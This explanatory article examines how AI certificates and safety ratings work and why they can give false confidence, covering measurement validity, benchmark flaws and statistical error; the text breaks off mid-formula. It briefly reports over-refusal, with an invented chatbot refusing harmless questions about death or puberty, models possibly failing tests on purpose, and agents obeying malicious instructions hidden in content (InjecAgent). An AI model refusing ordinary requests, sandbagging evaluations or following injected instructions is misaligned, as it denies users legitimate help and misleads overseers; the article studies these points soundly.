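# Can AI Systems Be Labelled Reliably? The Measurement Science Behind Certificates and Ratings, and the Risk of False Confidence

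## What a label on an AI system claims

A label on an AI system is a short public statement about the system's quality or safety, such as a seal, a grade, a rating or a standard fact sheet. Companies, industry groups and governments issue labels because most people who buy or use an AI system cannot test it themselves. The idea comes from older product labels like the energy ratings on refrigerators. Many labels rest on certification, a formal statement by an independent body that a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements. (People also use "label" for notices that mark a picture or a text as AI-generated. Those notices are a separate subject.)

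A label is usually based on an evaluation, which is a systematic test of what an AI system does or can do. One common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare systems. Evaluation is easiest when a system has one job, such as spotting tumours in scans. It is harder for a general-purpose model, which people can use for many tasks its developer did not specify in advance. It is harder still for an agent, a system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as browsing or running code. Some of the newest labels are for agents.

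### One label, seven inferences

UiPath is a software company that sells agents for automating office work. It has been listed since 26 February 2026 in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit. The *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026) records that the company is certified under AIUC-1, a standard for agents. According to the entry, the standard covers six qualities of one particular AI product, including safety, privacy and accountability. The evidence comes from quarterly red teaming, in which testers attack the system to make it misbehave, and a yearly review of operational, legal and technical controls.

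Imagine a purchasing manager at a bank who reads this entry and then lets a UiPath agent process customers' invoices. The manager has accepted seven inferences, probably without noticing most of them:

1. The property is well defined. "Safety" and "accountability" must mean something definite enough for two competent people to agree on whether an agent has them.
2. The test measures that property (specialists call this construct validity). IT Brief UK reported that AIUC-1 evaluations use more than 2,000 risk scenarios, on matters such as data protection and resistance to attack. The manager has to assume that an agent which does well on those scenarios is safe in the sense the bank cares about.
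3. The score is accurate. A second run of the same test would give about the same result, and the pass mark sits in a sensible place.
4. The result holds in real use, where the invoices, the staff and the attackers differ from the ones in the test.
5. The product on sale is the one that the testers examined. The registry entry gives the company's name but no product's. IT Brief UK listed three products within the certificate's scope: Intelligent Extraction Processing, Agents and Autopilot. A customer who buys something else from UiPath has no certificate for it, and the three products themselves may change after the audit.
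6. The certifier, the body that checks the evidence and issues the label, is competent and honest.
7. The reader understands the claim. UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification* told customers that AIUC-1 and a second certificate, for the company's management of AI, together "create complete confidence". The registry entry promises a good deal less than that.

The manager needs all seven inferences to be true. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all seven were true would be 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 per cent. A label can therefore mislead even when every step behind it looks fairly solid. The 48 per cent is an illustration, not an estimate for any actual label, because real inferences are not independent and a small failure in one of them may do no harm.

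The order of the claims also matters. A careful audit cannot make up for a test that measures the wrong thing, and an accurate score for last year's version may be no use to someone buying this year's. Errors can make a product look worse than it is as well as better. A noisy test can fail a good product, and people then rely on that product less than they should.

### Seals, grades, fact sheets and conformity marks

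A seal shows only that a product passed, not by how much. A grade has several steps, so buyers can compare products, but they have to trust that a one-step difference reflects a real difference between the systems.

Fact sheets, by contrast, report results and leave the verdict to the reader. The best-known form in AI is the model card, in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, judged model cards and fact sheets useful but rather technical, and studied a simpler alternative based on the EU energy label. They showed 16 practitioners prototype labels for two image-classification models, then longer documents for one of the models, including a research paper, a model card and a fact sheet. The interviewees liked that the labels were simpler. One compared the label to something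 from a washing-machine shop and called it "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". Eleven of the 16 rated themselves as AI engineers or experts, so the interviews are weak evidence of how the general public would read such a label.

A conformity mark is a legal instrument showing authorities and buyers that somebody has taken responsibility for a product's compliance with a law. It does not rank the product against its competitors.

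Labels also differ in what they describe, which is easy to miss when their logos appear on the same web page. AIUC-1 describes a product. Other certificates describe an organisation. ABC UK's *ABC, AAM partner to advance trust in AI across global media* announced one for media and advertising organisations that want to demonstrate responsible AI practices. A label can also describe a process, such as how a developer designed and documented a particular system, or a person. In September 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) launched a certification for people who build with MCP, a protocol for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. It attests that the holder understands the protocol's architecture and security, but a team of certified builders could still ship an unsafe agent.

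### What the main schemes attest

#### The EU's CE marking

The CE marking already appears on toys and electrical goods sold in Europe. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends it to "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Springlex's *Article 48 CE marking* reproduces the legal definition, under which the marking is the provider's own indication that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 129*, a law firm's copy of the Act's preamble, high-risk systems should bear the marking so that they can move freely within the internal market.

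For most high-risk uses the provider checks itself. The European Commission's *Article 43* page, which shows the text from before an amendment in 2026, sorts the systems into three groups:

- For seven of the eight areas of use that the Act lists in its Annex III, the provider follows "internal control", with no outside body involved.
- For the eighth area, biometrics, the provider may choose internal control only if it has applied recognised technical standards or specifications. Otherwise it must bring in a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved.
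- AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate goes through the assessment which those laws prescribe.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the three checks that make up internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines the technical documentation against the legal requirements, and verifies that the design and development process matches that documentation. The documentation has to include the provider's test results, but none of the checks requires a new test by anyone else. In principle, a buyer can tell from the marking which of the two routes the provider took. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 48* page, a notified body's identification number follows the marking wherever such a body was responsible for the assessment, so a marking with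 no number means that the provider assessed itself.

None of this binds providers yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Both dates are later than originally planned. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law of 8 July 2026, legislators wrote that delays in preparing technical standards, among other things, had made compliance more burdensome than they had expected.

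The Act's requirements are broad, so engineers need standards that turn terms like "accuracy" into something they can check. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for writing them. Once the EU cites one of these "harmonised" standards in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, but the two bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one in August 2025.

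They have now finished one, EN 18286, which according to Digital Policy Alert was adopted on 12 July 2026 and entered into force as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. It is a standard for organisations, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes its requirements for the quality management system of a company that provides AI systems. The rest were still under development in October. The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, had gone out for comment in May, with publication planned for January 2027. The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed.

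The CE marking will make a claim about a product, but the only harmonised standard behind it so far concerns the company that makes the product. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points their developers to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

#### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for an organisation's "AI management system", meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. A certificate means that an auditor examined those arrangements, mostly through documents, records and interviews, and found that they meet the standard. Accreditation bodies check the auditors. Lagonsin (2026), in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*, reported in September that the Australian company had become one of only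 four certification bodies with approval for this standard from the accreditation system of Australia and New Zealand.

The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers management and does not test how any particular system behaves. It overlaps with the new European standard. *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, points companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 to a mapping between their existing management system and the AI Act's obligations. Even if a company held both certificates, a buyer would still not know how often its chatbot gives a wrong answer.

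#### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched the AIUC-1 certificate in 2025. According to ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate, AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in six areas, and the detailed controls depend on what each agent can do. AIUC runs the technical tests, and an accredited auditor collects the other evidence and writes the report.

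The assessment begins with a choice of which agents to include. The Cloud Security Alliance says the whole process usually takes four to eight weeks and that its first steps are finding and fixing gaps. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, another vendor's account, says that testers then look for problems such as hallucinations (invented facts presented as true) and unsafe use of tools, and that the vendor mitigates what they find before the final report. The certificate therefore describes the agent after repairs. This is a reasonable way to improve a product, but a reader who sees only the seal cannot know how many faults testers found in the first round.

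In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify. Vendors can meet some of the safety and society requirements with documentation alone. The certificate reflects the annual audit, so Zeltser recommends that buyers also ask for the latest quarterly retest.

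The scheme spread quickly in the second half of 2026. In July, certified companies became able to show an AIUC-1 "trustmark" in the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR Registry (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*). In October, the main professional body of American accountants joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification, which the partners presented as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). In November, the finance-software company BlackLine announced that it had earned AIUC-1 and said it was the first platform of its kind to do so (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

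#### AILuminate and Singapore's testing work

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic groups, released its AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. AILuminate gives chat models one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent". The grade reflects how often a model gave unsafe answers to a large set of test prompts, many of them secret, in 12 hazard categories such as violent crime and self-harm. Other AI models score the answers, and the grade depends partly on a comparison with reference models. Nobody inspects the developer's management or paperwork. Of the schemes here, AILuminate is the closest to a pure test result, and its grades cover only chat answers in those 12 categories.

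Singapore's government began with testing methods. Its AI Verify framework, launched in 2022, lets a company run technical tests on its own system and answer questions about its processes. The resulting report has no pass or fail, and the framework's makers say that it does not guarantee a safe or unbiased system. In July 2024 the minister Josephine Teo announced plans for guidelines under which the makers of generative AI apps would tell users about data, test results and remaining risks, much like the leaflet in a box of medicine. A 2025 pilot paired specialist testing firms with companies deploying generative AI, mainly to learn how such testing should work.

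### "Too nascent" for certification

The UK's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) is a government body and one of the most experienced testers of advanced AI models. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, its October 2024 account of what it learned in its first year, describes independent evaluations as a "snapshot" of a system's capabilities and weaknesses. But the institute considered the science "too nascent" for evaluations to serve as certification, which it took to mean "confident assurances that a particular system is 'safe'".

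The same article gives a fair idea of why. The institute used four kinds of test:

- Automated question sets and tasks are cheap and cover a lot of ground, but they do not mirror real use, and the institute warned against drawing strong claims from them alone.
- Agent evaluations give a model tools and a multi-step task, for instance finding a hidden piece of text on a target computer. Whether to build narrow tasks of this sort or larger, more realistic ones was an open question.
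- Expert red teaming goes deeper, but it is expensive, and the experts usually tried each scenario only once.
- Human studies compare people who have AI help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. They take too long to cover every danger.

All four shared an underlying problem that the institute called elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do. Better prompts, extra training or additional software can reveal abilities that a first test missed, and the institute admitted that its own efforts fell far short of what a determined user could achieve. Its staff also worried that future systems might be manipulated into failing particular tests. Testers who get a model to help plan a cyberattack have shown that it can, but if they fail, which is the result a safety certificate needs, the model may be incapable of it or they may not have tried hard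 enough.

The institute used a stricter standard than certifiers normally do. A certificate ordinarily attests that something meets stated requirements, and auditors can already provide that for AI, as AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 show. The institute ruled out the stronger claim that a system is safe, but a buyer may well take a seal to mean exactly that.

The 2024 sentence is still in the published article, under a note about the institute's change of name. But 2024 is a long time ago in so young a field, so the sentence may not reflect the institute's view of the tests available now. The institute's primary role is still to test new types of model before and after release, according to *AI safety*, an October briefing from the House of Commons Library (Rough, 2026). Rough also notes that the government has not introduced the binding rules it promised in 2024 for the most powerful models.

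## Defining the property that is measured

A kitchen scale can be checked against a standard weight, but there is no equivalent standard for safety. "Safe", "fair" and "trustworthy" are constructs, abstract properties that testers have to infer from things they can observe, such as how often a chatbot helps with a dangerous request. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) contrasts constructs with criteria, which testers can measure directly. A tester can measure accuracy at arithmetic, a criterion, by giving a model sums and counting the right answers, but those answers are only weak evidence of the model's intelligence, which is a construct.

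Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because personality traits can't be observed directly either. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote the classic paper on it in 1955. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes their rule, which is roughly that a test needs construct validation whenever people read it as a measure of a quality that can't be measured directly. Samuel Messick later broadened the idea, and in 1995 he named two main ways a test can mismeasure its construct. On the modern view, validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) summarises. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this way of thinking to machine learning in 2021, focusing mainly on fairness.

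GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions, shows why the interpretation matters. Salaudeen and colleagues checked three claims that people might base on a high score:

- The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA mostly supports this.
- The model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences in general. This needs more evidence, because GPQA covers three sciences in one format.
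- The model can reason at graduate level. GPQA largely fails to support this.

The test and the score are the same in all three cases, so the validity of a label based on GPQA would depend on which of those sentences the issuer printed.

### From a word to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide measurement into four levels, adapting a scheme that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001:

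1. The background concept is everything that people mean by a word.
2. The systematised concept is one explicit definition. It says which observable signs count and how they add up.
3. The measurement instrument is the practical apparatus, such as the instructions for annotators, the scoring rules and any software that classifies answers.
4. The measurements are the numbers that come out.

Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often skip from the first level to the third. The definition is then embedded in the scoring code, which makes it hard for parents, regulators and other outsiders to challenge.

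The claim that a chatbot is "safe for children", for example, involves a very broad background concept. Common Sense Media's *Risk assessments*, which review AI products for young people, list eight principles that go well beyond harmful content, such as using data responsibly and supporting human relationships.

At the second level, someone has to choose how to define the property, and three papers on child safety do so in different but reasonable ways. *MinorBench* (2025) treats safety as refusing requests that are unsafe for a child. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) assesses whether the response suits a child aged 7 to 11, including whether it offers guidance and sets boundaries. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) separates children aged 7 to 12 from adolescents aged 13 to 17.

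Arif and colleagues based their instrument on the definition. They wrote realistic children's questions in ten categories, and their measurements are the scores from 1 to 5 that another AI model gave each response, using a rubric drawn from developmental psychology.

The following example uses invented figures. Two chatbots each receive 200 messages from children. A hundred are requests that no child should get help with, such as where to buy vapes. The other hundred are ordinary or awkward questions about homework, death or puberty. Chatbot A is very cautious and often refuses to discuss death or puberty.

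| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable requests refused, out of 100 | 96 | 85 |
| Other questions answered well, out of 100 | 55 | 90 |
| Definition 1: refuses unsuitable requests | 96% | 85% |
| Definition 2: responds well to whatever a child sends | 75.5% | 87.5% |

A is safer under the first definition and B is safer under the second, and neither tester has made a mistake. A parent whose child tends to seek out harmful material might sensibly prefer A, while a parent whose child wants to talk about a dead grandmother might prefer B.

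The top-scoring model in real tests can also change with the category measured. In *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, Herlin reported results from KORA, a benchmark with 25 risk categories. Claude Haiku 4.5 led on education and academic integrity, but OpenAI's models scored highest on online safety.

The reversals can be much larger for agents. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the same 18 models through several agent-safety benchmarks, including AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and InjecAgent, which measures whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. On a scale where 1 is safest, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.89 on AgentHarm and 0.32 on InjecAgent, while GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.42 and 0.94. Each model was the safest of the 18 on one test, and Llama-3.1-8B was the second least safe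 on the other. These are older models and the team ran each test only once per model, but noise is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The two benchmarks measure different behaviour, so Wang and colleagues do not conclude that either is invalid. Labelling either score "agent safety" would be misleading, however, because each covers only one kind of behaviour.

### Evidence that a test fits its construct

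Specialists look for several kinds of evidence that a test measures what its name promises. Four of them matter most here:

- Content validity: the test covers all the important parts of the construct. A child-safety test with no questions about loneliness or self-harm would fail on this count.
- Criterion validity: the scores agree with a standard that people already trust, for example the judgement of child psychologists who read the same conversations. Where the standard is behaviour in later real use, specialists speak of predictive validity.
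- Convergent validity: the scores agree with those from other tests of the same construct.
- Discriminant validity: the scores differ from those on tests of other constructs. If a child-safety test ranked chatbots in exactly the same order as an algebra test, it would be hard to believe that it measured child safety.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a case where good evidence of this sort can be gathered, that of software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease has a clinical definition and leaves visible signs, and ophthalmologists can grade the same photographs. The label "safe" has no comparable definition or graders. Convergent validity is also hard to establish, because hardly any AI benchmarks have been validated, so a new test can usually be compared only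 with other doubtful ones.

Messick identifies two threats to a test's validity. Construct under-representation occurs when a test leaves out part of the construct, as when a test of child safety contains only requests that a chatbot ought to refuse. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores depend on something other than the construct.

BBQ, a popular benchmark for social bias, illustrates the second threat. One item mentions a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may pick the man, but so may a model that reasons badly, and both errors count the same in the accuracy score. AgentHarm has a related weakness. Wang and colleagues scored safety as one minus the share of the harmful task that the agent completed, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails can score as high as one that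 refuses.

Sometimes the scoring rule is to blame. R-Judge, another benchmark that Wang and colleagues examined, shows a model records of what agents did and asks whether each record is unsafe. Its headline score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

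Suppose a program ignores the records and answers "unsafe" every time. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision equals the proportion of records that are unsafe, which is 0.527 in R-Judge. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. The program would also qualify for a label with a pass mark of 0.65.

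### The Oxford-led review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), led from the University of Oxford, is the largest survey of such faults. It started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an AI model screened those down to 522. People then read the remaining papers and kept 445, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

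Twenty-nine experts coded the papers with a fixed set of questions about how each benchmark defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its conclusions. The main results were:

- 78.2 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring. Of those definitions, 47.8 per cent concerned contested ideas, such as "harmlessness", which have many possible definitions or no clear one.
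- 61.2 per cent treated the subject as a composite of several abilities or qualities.
- Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks.
- 53.4 per cent offered some evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure.
- 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

Multiplying the first two figures in that list shows that only about 41 per cent of all the benchmarks had a definition that was both stated and widely agreed.

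Most papers in the review had one main reviewer. In a sample of 46 papers coded by two people, agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the review's percentages are best read as rough. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, some of which may matter more to commercial labels than any conference benchmark. Still, even if half the papers were miscoded, the overall picture would not be good, because very few papers did well on every count.

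### Safety scores that track capability

A failure of discriminant validity would be especially bad for a safety label. If a safety test mostly measured how capable a model is, bigger models would earn better safety grades even if nobody had made them safer. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) called this *Safetywashing* and checked for it in three steps.

The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. Finally, they computed the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means that both rank the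 models in the same order, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to score worse on safety.

| Benchmark | What it is supposed to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Grasp of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −0.37 |
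| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. So ETHICS and TruthfulQA looked like capability tests, while other safety benchmarks clearly did not. A safety score that correlates highly with capability adds little to what a buyer could learn from a general ranking of models. The benchmark can still be useful, because more capable systems may have fewer accidents.

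Those models are now very old, and newer findings are more complicated. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of them for the main analysis. They again found that some kinds of safety test, including those for ethics and bias, were more closely related to capability tests than to tests of the same kind. For example, BBQ's accuracy score tracked reasoning tests more closely than it tracked other bias tests. That score is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

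A newer finding is that safety tests labelled as measuring the same property often give inconsistent results. Correlations between tests of the same kind were frequently close to zero or negative for refusal, bias and the ability to detect unsafe content. A test's format often affected its results more than its subject did. Tests in which an AI judge scored free-form answers gave more similar results than tests on the same topic did. Results for gender and race within one bias benchmark were more alike than results for gender across two benchmarks.

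Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement might mean the tests are bad, or that "bias" is really several different things. They also found that benchmarks for over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests, worked as intended. These benchmarks measured something clearly distinct from capability, and models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on them. This is the same trade-off as between the two imaginary chatbots. The main patterns held for models released both before and after October 2024, so progress in AI has not removed them.

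### Whether a model can be safe at all

*AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on their site AI as Normal Technology, disputes the assumption made so far that safety belongs to the thing under test. Their best example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that lure people to a harmful web page. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline with a link in it. The harm is in the page behind the link, which is not shown to the model. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails at all. They make the same point about biological weapons, since most of the questions an attacker would ask are about biology in general. They think testers should stop asking whether a model can be misused, because "the answer is always yes".

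The argument is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor say it applies less strongly to problems like bias and accidents. They also admit exceptions. Sexual images of children, for example, are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense to ask whether a model will produce them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) goes further, calling claims that a component is safe "merely technical artifice" if they don't specify a context of use.

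Child-safety tests provide some of the best evidence that a model's score depends on context. KORA's testers ran every model twice, once normally and once after telling it that it was talking to a child of a certain age. Herlin reports that all 32 models scored higher when told this, by 26 points on average. Scores in *MinorBench* also rose sharply when the instructions stated that the user was 12. Only the instructions changed between runs, so a model has no definite "child-safety score" until somebody specifies them, and in practice the company that builds the app writes them. KORA has since tested 11 finished apps.

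Cullen's May 2024 reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agreed with many of these points but rejected the blanket claim. Cullen argued that some safeguards work best inside the model and others around it. A similar argument applies to measurement. A tester can ask a model how to grow a dangerous pathogen and have experts mark the answers. The result describes what the model can explain under the test conditions, and it is relevant to every product that contains the model. But whether the knowledge leads to harm depends on who is asking, what equipment they have and what other defences exist. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this, since they want testers to build realistic attacks that give early warning of what new models make possible.

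The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Testing brakes separately from cars is useful, but a certificate for the brakes does not show that the car is safe on ice. A label can reasonably attest that a model refused 98 per cent of a stated set of requests under stated instructions. But "safe for children" is a claim about an app, its settings and the children who use it, so a test of the underlying model is not enough to support it.

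### Combining several properties into one grade

Even if testers have a good measure of each property, a label with a single grade still has to combine those measures. Safe Space Alliance's *Conversational AI Agent Safety Rating (CAASR) Report 2025* combined 20 metrics, including violence, misinformation and privacy, into one rating from A+ to F. The highest-rated product, ChatKids, got a D+ with 68 per cent compliance.

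Composites are legitimate in themselves. Doctors rate newborn babies with the Apgar score, which adds up five signs that need not vary together. But somebody has to choose the parts and their weights, and two more invented products show how the weights can change the ranking. C scores 90 on handling self-harm and 60 on privacy, and D scores 70 and 85. With equal weights, D ranks higher, by 77.5 to 75. If self-harm counts for 60 per cent, C ranks higher, by 78 to 76. The order changes when the weight on self-harm passes about 56 per cent, and further testing of either product cannot show whether the weight should be above or below that figure.

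Weights produced by principal component analysis reflect how products differ, not what matters to people. If every chatbot leaked children's data equally often, the privacy scores would not vary, and the method would give privacy no weight. Data on real injuries would be more useful, because they could show how often each kind of failure leads to harm, but someone would still have to decide how many leaked diaries are as bad as one child encouraged to self-harm. Mukundan and colleagues note that the choice of components and weights defines what an index represents, so statistical fit cannot determine that choice.

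A score without explicit weights still weights its topics. In a plain average of 20 metrics, a topic with four metrics counts four times as much as a topic with one. In a test that reports one failure rate over all its prompts, the number of prompts on each topic sets that topic's weight, usually without anyone having discussed it.

Averaging is a choice too, since it lets a product offset a terrible result in one area with good results elsewhere. Some medical licensing exams prevent this by failing candidates who make certain critical errors, whatever their other marks. Peh and colleagues use a similar rule in a test of how well people work with AI, where a serious failure caps the grade instead of taking off a few points. An AI label could likewise cap the grade of any chatbot that encourages self-harm. The issuer would then have to say which failures are bad enough to trigger the cap.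 That is also a value judgement, but a parent can at least read it and disagree.

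## Measurement error and pass marks

Suppose everyone accepts a certifier's definition of a harmful answer, and the pass mark is a harmful-answer rate of 1 per cent. A chatbot gives eight harmful answers to 1,000 test prompts, a rate of 0.8 per cent, so it appears to pass.

But the certifier wants to know how the chatbot handles all the prompts of this kind that people might send, and the test contains only a sample of them. Another sample might have produced five failures, or eleven. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out the statistics by treating test questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. If every answer simply passes or fails, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and the true rate, is

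SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured rate and n is the number of prompts. Here it comes to √(0.008 × 0.992 / 1,000), or 0.28 percentage points. Miller recommends printing it next to every score. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score should contain the true rate about 95 per cent of the time.

That range is unreliable when there are only a few failures, so an exact limit is better for a pass mark. The one-sided 95 per cent upper limit is the highest true failure rate at which eight or fewer failures would still turn up one time in 20. Here it is about 1.4 per cent, so the chatbot could be well over the pass mark. The limit is about 1.05 per cent with five failures and 0.91 per cent with four, so a chatbot must have four or fewer failures to show, at this level of confidence, that it meets the standard.

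### Related prompts

All of this assumes that the prompts are independent, and often they aren't. A test writer may take one request and reword it several times, or ask ten questions about the same passage. Miller's correction adds a term for prompts that belong to the same group:

SE (clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different prompts in the same group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all such pairs, each counted in both orders. If prompts in a group tend to succeed or fail together, the sum is positive and the error grows.

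The correction can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and when Miller applied the formula to real results, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It nearly doubled for MGSM, which translates the same maths problems into several languages, but rose by only a tenth for RACE-H.

If the 1,000 prompts in the example were 200 requests in five wordings each, and all five wordings always failed together, the test would contain only 200 independent observations. The standard error would be 0.63 points instead of 0.28. Buyers can learn very little from a label that advertises "1,000 tests" unless it also gives the number of distinct requests.

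### Luck, wording and bad prompts

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models. Most of the runs were repeated attempts by agents at the same tasks, and the same agent frequently got different results under identical conditions. A single run can therefore make a product look better than it is by luck, even if nobody deliberately picks the best of several.

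Repeating each prompt makes a score more precise, up to a point. In an example of Miller's where the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, two answers per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds in that example, because repeats provide no information about the questions that the test left out. Miller advises against turning down the model's "temperature", the setting that controls randomness, to reduce the variance, since this changes the behaviour under test. A model that gets a question right 60 per cent of the time at its usual setting may get it right every time at a lower one, so the score would no longer describe the model as people use it.

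Scores also depend on how prompts are worded. The Princeton researchers found that agents often coped well with technical faults, such as a service timing out, but failed when someone phrased the same request differently. The child-safety scores that rose by 26 points when testers mentioned the user's age are an extreme example. Standard errors do not include this variation if every prompt follows one template.

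Testers have no neutral prompt wording to use as a default. The July 2026 guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU), recommends the same scoring rules for every model but not always the same prompts. Testers who want to know what a model can do at its best may have to adapt the prompts to it. The guide recommends recording each change and its effect.

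Some prompts are faulty. The Princeton team found errors in the answer key of τ-bench, a customer-service test for agents, so that agents lost marks for correct work. Errors can also raise scores. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit in which an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of τ-bench's airline tasks. The paper also gives an invented example of a scoring rule that looks for the word "Paris" in answers about the capital of France. The rule would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time, so repeating the test would not expose the fault.

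Contamination, where a model has seen the test prompts or very similar ones during training, is harder to spot. Suppose a chatbot's true failure rate is 1.5 per cent, but it has seen 400 of the 1,000 prompts before and handles all of those safely. It will fail about nine of the other 600, so it will score 0.9 per cent and pass. Making the test ten times longer would not help if the same proportion had leaked. The usual defence is to keep the test prompts secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* described a US government programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen, starting with models that handle both images and text.

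### When another AI model marks the answers

People can't read every answer in a large test, so an AI judge usually marks them. Suppose the judge misses 20 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. If a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and ten are harmful, a true rate of 1 per cent, the judge catches eight of those and also flags about five harmless ones, so the measured rate is about 1.3 per cent. A second chatbot with a true rate of 0.2 per cent gets a measured rate of about 0.7 per cent. The first chatbot gives harmful answers five times as often as the second, but its measured rate is only about twice as high.

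If m is the proportion of harmful answers that the judge misses, and f is the proportion of harmless ones that it flags, then

measured rate = true rate × (1 − m) + (1 − true rate) × f

and therefore

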